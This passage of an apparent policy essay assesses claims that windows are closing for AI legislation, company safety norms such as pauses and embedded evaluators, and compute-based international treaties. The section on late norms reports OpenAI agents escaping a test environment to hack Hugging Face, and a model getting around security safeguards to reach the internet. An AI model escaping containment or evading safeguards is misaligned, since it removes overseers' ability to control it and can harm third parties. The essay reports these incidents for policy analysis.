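Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). In exit polls, more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). That figure includes both people worried about dangerous models and people worried about their electricity bills. Hashim thought AI had decided few votes outside some local contests (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

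In September, Senator Kennedy predicted that passing a broad AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck session after them. No such bill passed before the midterms. On 4 December, with a month of the lame-duck session left, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that Democrats were preparing for the new Congress.

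They have plenty of plans. In a letter of 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) asked for a "day-one plan" with independent evaluation of models, a select committee on AI, and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human control. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, responded by proposing mandatory independent evaluation and legal liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer, not Van Hollen, announced the party's leadership team for the new Congress on 3 December (Senate Democratic Caucus, 2026, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*).

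Hashim expects a strong law in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Based on the projections he used, Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone votes and no Democrat defects.

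So the federal window depends mainly on whether Trump will sign an AI bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to leave room only for light regulation, and welcomes that. Hashim thinks Trump could be persuaded to sign something he would have refused a year earlier, by the election defeat and by AI companies no longer wanting to fight Congress. But Hashim wrote this the morning after the election and admitted that nothing is certain with Trump. If Trump refuses and Congress can't override him, the next opening will probably come when a new president takes office in January 2029.

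Some of what Democrats want doesn't need the president's signature. From 3 January 2027 they can issue subpoenas, and Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a running list of the AI investigations Democrats have announced in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Legislators could learn more from investigations about what companies do with unreleased models, even if the president vetoes their bills for two years.

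Legislators can also waste an open window. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run an AI policy advocacy group, think Schumer did so as majority leader in 2023, when he held much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. The journalist Casey Newton drew a similar warning from efforts to regulate social media. Public anger was high after the 2016 election, but Congress never passed meaningful rules, and judges and juries did most of the regulating, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

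### How preemption could close the states' window

American states have acted while Congress has not, so a federal statute preempting state laws would be the surest way to close the legal window. States could not then reopen it by electing new governors or writing better bills. They would have to wait for Congress to change the statute or for it to expire.

Congress came close to stopping states from enforcing most AI laws in 2025. In May the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred enforcement for ten years. That version would have blocked SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 until 2035. The Senate rejected the freeze. Republicans tried again in November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

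Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration disliked. A president can sue and attach some conditions to grants, but can't cancel a state law by order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center makes this argument and has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

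By June 2026 supporters of preemption were offering a national framework in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted one that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Within a week a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026).

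The White House offered to back federal laws on children's online safety, digital copies of people's voices and faces, and age checks if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan turned their draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January, it expires, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

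After a year and a half of attempts, no federal statute overrides the states' frontier laws. The election makes a freeze on state laws alone much less likely, but it may improve the odds of a bargain, because Trump and many companies want one national rule, Democrats want strong safety duties, and each side can block the other. Hashim expects any law that passes to include some preemption, though narrower than the FRONTIER Act's.

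The wording of such a bargain determines whether it closes anything. Some federal laws set a floor, like the federal minimum wage, which many states exceed. Others set a ceiling, like the 1965 cigarette law that kept states from requiring stronger warnings. A ceiling would have prevented Illinois from adding audits to what California and New York already required. An expiry date also matters, because it would give the states their powers back without another vote in Congress.

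### What Europe's early law locked in

The European Union acted first, but it has since delayed part of its law. The AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. The European Parliament and member states agreed in 2026 to move the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

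The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI uses by sixteen months before they applied to anyone. That disappointed people who hoped an early law would secure protection before industry organized against it, though it also eased the fear that such a law would entrench mistakes. The statute still held up better than Biden's order, which his successor revoked in a day with one signature. Opponents in Europe had to win over the Parliament and most of the governments, and on high-risk uses they mainly got a delay. The rules for general-purpose models began on schedule.

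Delaying the high-risk rules has permanently closed part of the window for some products, even though the law is still coming. The rules mostly don't apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the maker later changes the design significantly. A hiring program first sold in 2027 may therefore avoid duties it would have faced under the original date, for as long as its design stays much the same.

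An enacted law can also be weak in practice. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the EU set aside only €1 billion to implement and enforce the Act, and that France and Germany lobbied successfully to soften its rules for the models underlying many AI products. They also see little sign so far that other countries are copying it. Leicht thought in 2024 that the Act had used up much political goodwill for a doubtful effect on advanced AI. The delay partly supports his view, but the general-purpose AI rules, which safety advocates had mainly worked for, survived.

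### Preparing for the next window

If windows reopen after accidents, governments can decide now what they will need when one does. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving AI safety institutes formal powers to respond in a crisis, writing down in advance the conditions that trigger those powers, and building ways to shut down or repair a dangerous model quickly. They warn that the window closes when attention shifts, a new crisis arrives, or the groups that benefited from the old arrangements recover.

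This preparation takes longer than a vote, which a frightened parliament can hold in a day. An institute needs money, as well as years to hire specialists and earn trust. Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, and Wilkinson and colleagues estimate that a major AI company spends more than that in a week. Leicht, who worries about acting too soon, reached nearly the same conclusion. When people who disagree about timing recommend the same step, a legislator can take it without first deciding whether the window is closing.

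In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The administration lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal talks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. The government could therefore stop a release without SB 1047 or any federal AI statute. But it did so with a law written to control exports, and neither the companies nor the public could know in advance what would lead it to impose or lift restrictions.

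Ramzanali and Lenhart call the accumulation of such workarounds "regulatory debt", after "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that let them ship a product on time but make every later change harder. Congress builds up regulatory debt when it leaves officials to stretch laws meant for other industries. AI companies also depend on data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, which Congress never properly regulated either. So a law that covers only a few frontier developers would leave much of the debt in place. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency with powers over safety, competition and data.

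They use a popular proposal to show how the debt makes later legislation harder. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested that the AI industry police itself through a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA enforces federal securities laws, and a government agency approves its work. Without a similar law and agency for AI, the new body would have little to enforce except standards the companies wrote. An idea that might take one bill in finance would need several in AI, because Congress would first have to pass the missing law and create the agency.

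This is a good description of how delay can make acting harder, but Ramzanali and Lenhart don't measure how much harder. Some old laws also fit AI well. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the swindler uses AI. And the comparison with software suggests that the problem is reversible, since programmers do rewrite bad code, though it takes work. The idea is most useful against the view, common among people who think time is short, that any law is better than none. Lehane wanted "meaningful action over policy perfection". A narrow law passed in that spirit would add to the debt if Congress then considered the job done.

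### Which legal windows close

So far, the chance to pass some kind of AI law has closed only temporarily. California got another chance after a year, and Congress may get one in January 2027, roughly two years after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Claims that a particular session is the last chance have a poor record in these cases, and a veto in 2027 would more likely delay a federal law until there is another president than prevent one permanently.

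Delay has made it harder to pass a strong law. Two years after Newsom's veto, companies in California still face no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and they now have more money and political experience to resist one. But public alarm and more capable models have recently reduced that difficulty, enough that requiring approval before a model's release, which once seemed unattainable, is now a serious possibility in Congress.

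A window can close permanently when a law has to come before the thing it governs. Legislators can't require tests for a model that people have already downloaded, and the EU's delay will let some high-risk systems onto the market under the old rules. In such cases, a deadline can be real even though the legislature will meet again next year.

Federal preemption could close the states' window for three years, ten years or indefinitely, but so far it hasn't closed it at all. A false alarm could also do the most harm here. A legislator who believes that 2027 is the last chance may accept a weak federal law that permanently bars states from setting stricter rules, which would help close the window that has stayed open longest. A weak law is much safer to pass in a hurry if it expires or lets states go further.

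## Judging claims about norms inside AI companies

AI companies follow many rules that no law requires, covering how they test a model, who may use it first and whether outsiders may check their work. People who want stricter norms often argue that companies must adopt them early. The founders of a small company choose its staff and set its habits, and later recruits learn those habits from the people already there. A few companies can also agree on norms more easily than many can. They say it will be too late to adopt the norms once companies have thousands of employees, public shareholders and many rivals.

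This argument for hurrying depends on the claims that norms adopted early will last and that companies can't adopt new ones late. Hurrying would achieve little if early norms didn't last, and there would be little need for it if companies could adopt norms late.

A norm that collapses when one company breaks it is harder to maintain with more companies. If each company independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three companies and 19% with sixteen.

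### What happened to the early norms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the largest to produce spam and fake news. It released the others in May, August and November, and by November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the largest version in August, so the delay kept such a model from the public for about six months.

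A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), calls GPT-2 "quaint, not dangerous" in hindsight. Companies continued to restrict access to some new models after the fear about GPT-2 had faded. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020 only through its own servers, and in 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners first. But a company that keeps a model on its own servers can also charge for every use, so companies might have continued this practice without any concern for safety. Companies that gained more from publishing their models still did so. Meta let the public download Llama 2 in 2023, and OpenAI released downloadable language models again in August 2025.

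AI companies then began publishing safety frameworks, starting with Anthropic in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. Anthropic's framework matched safeguards to levels of danger, and the company promised to pause training if its models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they set themselves. Only three companies had frameworks before Seoul. By the end of 2025, twelve did, according to a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The summit probably deserves some credit for the increase, but nobody could penalize the eight signers that still had no framework.

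The promises to stop fared worse. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and OpenAI reserved a similar right in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, 29 months after making it. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that the science of measuring dangerous abilities had turned out less clear than it had hoped, and that governments had not followed with rules for all companies. Its new policy is hard to reconcile with the commitments it signed in Seoul.

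Anthropic kept the rest of its framework and began publishing regular Risk Reports. METR has reviewed several of them, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

OpenAI's framework has survived too, though Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the company's restructuring, argues that the framework has become less useful. OpenAI intended to review it every year and to update it before any model reached the "critical" level of danger. In August 2026 the company warned that GPT-6 Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks, and it paused some training. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and had begun to release Astra by early September. As of that month, OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, so it was working out the safeguards for a critical model when it might already have had one.

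In May 2026 OpenAI also published a second, narrower framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European rules. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking this one. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise to stop development at the critical level appears only in the older, voluntary framework. The early norm therefore helped produce a legal duty, but that duty leaves out the promise to stop, which would have been the most burdensome part for OpenAI.

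In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an even older promise to stop competing with another careful project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The company still has the charter, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was asking it to confirm that it stood by the promise and to explain how it had prepared to keep it. A norm can stay in a company's written commitments for eight years without outsiders knowing whether it would affect a decision.

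Early norms persist when they cost little or bring in money. Norms that would make a company fall behind its rivals have been much less durable, and people who say "act early" usually care most about those.

The early promises also may not have deserved to last unchanged. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the extra time well. Models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about how autonomous systems go wrong. This argument supports delaying a pause, but not dropping the promise in 2026, when by Amodei's account the models had become worth studying.

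### Norms that arrived late

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison (2026), it had 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development.

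The petition binds no company. Its signers were individuals who asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They also wrote that competition kept any one company from slowing alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Earlier that month, protesters in San Francisco had asked for a more binding commitment. They wanted the head of every major laboratory to publicly promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same, according to Sloan (2026) in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*.

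Embedding outside evaluators was the first late norm to change what a company did. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators about the same access as employees, without waiting for its rivals. By 20 October six METR staff had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove some information from them.

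In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose this, so readers know how much was withheld.

The evaluators also publicly disagreed with their host. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said soon afterwards that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, though the timing doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

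Before the evaluators arrived, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published disagreement answers part of this criticism, since an evaluator with no independence would be unlikely to publish it. But the objection about authority stands, because Anthropic could end METR's access and suffer only embarrassment, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

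In November 2026 OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A year earlier, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described OpenAI's policy of inviting outside experts to test its models. OpenAI has since given outsiders more access, while growing larger and coming under more competitive pressure.

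The norm that does the most harm if it comes late is the limit on using AI to improve AI. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would include a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a short waiting period itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

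Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He called the shorter wait an experiment that might grow longer. He hopes to formalize Anthropic's voluntary steps over time, but for now management can end the wait at any time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost laughably small. He supposes that AI might need six more generations of models once it starts improving itself. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Even those totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait. Häggström wants the companies to stop altogether. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier,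 Part 2"*, also prefers an immediate pause, though he calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction.

Anthropic gave up more with its other steps. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. It paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

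Anthropic did all this nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that autumn, after one of them got around security safeguards to reach the internet (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Neither company was small by then. So the claim that companies can't adopt norms late is false, at least for norms as modest as these.

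The companies didn't adopt these norms on a schedule, though. The Hugging Face attack frightened people inside the companies, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Someone who waits for a norm to be adopted late may be waiting for another accident, which could do more damage.

In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) suspects another motive, which is that slower frontier development would protect the companies already in the lead. That suspicion is reasonable for rules that would bind every company, but it explains much less about a six-week delay that Anthropic imposed only on itself.

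"Pacing" also has no settled meaning yet. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that if nobody works out now how to define and enforce it, policymakers will turn to a flawed version later. This is a fairly good claim about lead time, because specialists can draft definitions and enforcement rules before any company or government agrees to slow down.

### Does timing matter less than enforcement?

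Kaplan's reason for dropping the pause would have applied in any year. If a company loses by being careful when its rivals aren't, it has the same reason to break a promise whether it had fifty employees or five thousand when it made the promise.

A simple game with invented numbers shows why. Two companies each choose to slow down or to race. If both slow down, each gets 3 points, because they share a safer market. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a company gains a point by racing, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its outcome doesn't depend on the date.

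Now suppose someone fines a company 2 points for racing. Against a careful rival, a company gets 2 by racing and 3 by slowing down. Against a rival that races, it gets −1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Both companies therefore do better by slowing down, and the fine would have had the same effect in 2019.

The game leaves out some things that help voluntary norms. Real companies compete again with every new model, so a company can stay careful for as long as its rival does, provided it can tell whether the rival is being careful. The protesters' conditional promise relies on this kind of reciprocity. Embedded evaluators might show each company what its rival is doing, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pace.

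Careful companies may also gain influence over their rivals' safety practices, a benefit that the points leave out. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the employers they rejected which safety practice attracted them. Those companies, he writes, almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but doubts that the trade-off is a good one, because the method works best for a company in the lead. To use it, Anthropic has to race toward more powerful AI, which pushes the others to race too.

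Recruiting could plausibly spread a norm that is easy to follow, such as letting evaluators in, but it seems much too weak to make a company pause for a year. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. But Pachocki also wants the companies' frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. His support for outside enforcement makes it hard to argue that good habits would have been enough if the companies had formed them sooner.

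The objection is mostly right about norms that make a company fall behind its competitors. It goes too far if it means early norms are useless, because California legislators had working frameworks to copy when they wrote SB 53. Enforcement also sometimes has its own deadline.

### Terms that a restructuring or a share sale fixes

A chief executive can change a safety policy in an afternoon, but changing a company's charter or ownership usually requires other people's consent. Those people have the most influence just before they give it.

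OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' profits. In October 2025 it converted that company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have tried to block the change, obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing it, according to Not For Private Gain. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.

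The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that it had formally asked for a delay twice and had met no resistance. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own, and every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to name a second independent director within a year and had not done so after ten months. The public also doesn't know whether the committee heard about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

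The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits, which OpenAI had adopted in 2019, when it was small. Even a term in a company's ownership structure can be removed in the next restructuring, and people who want to keep it need a say in those negotiations.

Anthropic's window for adding a stronger safety duty to its charter narrowed on 19 November 2026, when it sold shares to the public. It was already a public benefit corporation, and it had set up a trust, whose members hold no stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. Before the offering, anyone who wanted the stronger duty had to persuade the founders and a limited number of private investors. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment generally needs the approval of the board and of shareholders with a majority of the votes. The shareholders now include people who bought on the existing terms, so a duty is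 harder to add and also harder to remove.

Amodei announced the 14-day wait eleven days after the offering, as a company policy rather than a term of the charter. The shares were up about 8% that morning, at $98.85. The offering price had been $83. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders punished the company for slowing down.

OpenAI reportedly plans its own public offering for 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the nonprofit will keep its power to appoint and remove directors afterwards, and that the safety committee will keep its rights. This claim of a closing window is better than most because it specifies the action, the company and the event. It is also plausible, because investors who have paid for shares will resist new limits on what they bought. Stronger terms would be harder to obtain after the offering,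 but not impossible, since the attorneys general could still enforce their existing agreements and legislators could still impose duties on the company.

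## Judging claims about international agreements

A government that restrains its own AI companies still has to worry about companies elsewhere, so many people want governments to limit AI together. When they warn that the chance is slipping away, they may mean that governments will lose the ability to enforce a limit, because inspectors will no longer be able to find the computers that could be used to break it, or that governments will become unwilling to agree on one. In 1946, for example, inspectors could probably have policed a deal on atomic energy, but Stalin probably wouldn't have accepted one.

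### What governments would have to enforce

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that governments are losing the ability to restrain AI, should they later decide they have to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers want governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a draft treaty under which governments would ban training above a set amount of compute. They would move all large groups of AI chips into data centers that inspectors could monitor, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research into better training methods, which let people do more with less compute. Each country would let its rivals check that it was complying. People could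 keep using existing models.

Scher and colleagues would ban AI training that uses more than 10^24 operations and require official approval from 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored building. The proposed limit is one hundredth of California's 10^26 threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, exceeded the proposed limit, using about 4 × 10^24 operations.

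No government has a law nearly this strict. Barnett accepts that a government willing to rely on company reports or legal liability could do without most of the regime, so the paper's window applies only to agreements that would stop or slow AI development with high confidence. Governments can make other agreements without having to find hidden chips. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

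### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments, in four groups, that could make this regime unworkable, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Five are "almost impossible" to reverse, six are "difficult" and four are "reversible". The paper has no scoring method, so each rating depends entirely on the reasons behind it.

| Development | Barnett's rating | Main support |
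|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | |
| Governments can't find existing chips | Difficult | Evidence of smuggling, but no count of hidden chips |
| Governments can't track new chips | Difficult | Evidence: chip factories are few and take a long time to copy |
| Owners defeat the monitoring | Reversible | Judgment: inspectors could have the chips switched off |
| **Thresholds** | | |
| Developers train across many small sites | Difficult | Published methods, plus judgment about how far they will go |
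| Training methods keep improving | Almost impossible | Evidence: several measured rates |
| A new kind of AI needs far less compute, or models gain ability by running longer | Almost impossible | Mostly judgment, which Barnett calls speculative |
| Limits on research fail | Difficult | Judgment |
| **Dangerous models** | | |
| Someone trains one | Almost impossible | Evidence that nobody can prove every copy is gone |
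| Someone releases one | Almost impossible | Evidence: files are easy to copy |
| One that can run and spread by itself gets out | Almost impossible | Mostly judgment |
| **Politics** | | |
| Society depends on AI or wants more of it | Difficult | Judgment |
| AI companies gain influence | Reversible | Evidence of lobbying, but judgment that it is reversible |
| States refuse inspections | Reversible | One precedent, the START nuclear treaties |
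| Nobody will punish violators | Reversible | Judgment |
| Power spreads to more countries, or the US and China fight | Difficult | Judgment |

The ratings are best supported for things people can copy, such as published methods and model files. The ratings for hardware are less certain, and the paper isn't entirely consistent about them. In its table, it rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse, but in its text it suggests that widespread proliferation might be "effectively irreversible". The milder rating is better because a government that controls the supply of new chips can wait for the old ones to wear out, although improved training methods make old chips more useful while they last.

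Barnett doesn't rate any of the five political developments as almost impossible to reverse. The ratings imply that governments can usually regain a lost willingness to agree, but that some losses of the ability to enforce an agreement are permanent. The paper gives no dates, because nobody knows how many hidden chips would be too many. Barnett infers that governments should act early.

### How long a compute threshold lasts

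A compute threshold works only while dangerous models need more compute than it allows. If better methods divide the compute needed for a capability by g every year, one that needs C operations today will need C/g^t in t years. For example, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 10^25 in two years if methods improve threefold a year, or about 3 × 10^24 if they improve sixfold. Barnett cites estimates of yearly improvement from threefold to sixtyfold.

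Legislators can lower the threshold, but a tenfold cut offsets only about 2.1 years of progress at a threefold annual rate, or 1.3 years at a sixfold rate.

An international agreement faces a harder limit once dangerous training fits on computers that nobody monitors. Sixteen chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second will perform about 5 × 10^23 in a year, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take them about 200 years. To finish the run in one year, they would need training methods 200 times as efficient. Reaching that point would take almost five years if methods improve threefold a year, three years at sixfold and less than 16 months at sixtyfold. Depending on the rate, the deadline therefore falls anywhere from early 2028 to late 2031.

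Governments could respond by monitoring smaller groups of chips. This becomes more burdensome until the dangerous training can run on an ordinary home computer, and then the window closes for good. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress may be slower than any of these rates for someone with few chips. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the sixteen chips would need more than eight years to catch up. But these runs used at most 10^19 operations and left out the later stages of training,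 which have produced much of the recent progress.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes why small and large developers might progress at different rates. Many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A hypothetical method might make a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A secret project with sixteen chips would then gain less from the leading laboratories' discoveries than the simple arithmetic implies, even if it learned them.

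### Models below the legal line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Jared Kaplan. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

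California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, so it can miss some of the most capable models in the world, although a company that has trained even one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer. From 2027 a state agency must review the definition every year, but only the legislature can change it.

The statement covers most, but not all, of the released models, and the strongest may have used more compute. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, puts leading models at around 10^27 FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks objects to Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 because small developers would struggle to pay for compliance. Amodei's version largely avoids this by exempting companies that earn and spend less than certain amounts. Sam McCandlish, an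 Anthropic co-founder, expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently.

A treaty against dangerous training can't safely ignore small groups the way a law can exempt small companies. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal would let researchers publish better methods, assuming inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to use them. A commenter replied that the news matters less if the most dangerous abilities still take more than 10^26 operations. Nobody outside the companies can check whether they do, because the companies usually keep their training compute secret.

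Governments could instead measure pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed common limits based partly on this measure. Under his proposal, laboratories would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the exchange of data but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't capture what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems.

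In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) instead propose auditing what companies use their chips for. In their example, a company slows down by cutting the work of making models more capable from 66% to 20% of its chip use. They think a basic audit would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Better methods wouldn't make this approach obsolete as quickly as they would a rule based on a fixed number of operations. But it works only on companies that auditors can visit, so it does nothing about hidden chips.

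### When small budgets catch up

Expensive models are easier to regulate because few organizations can afford them. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that this advantage is temporary. They model one developer who always spends $1,000 on training and another whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold.

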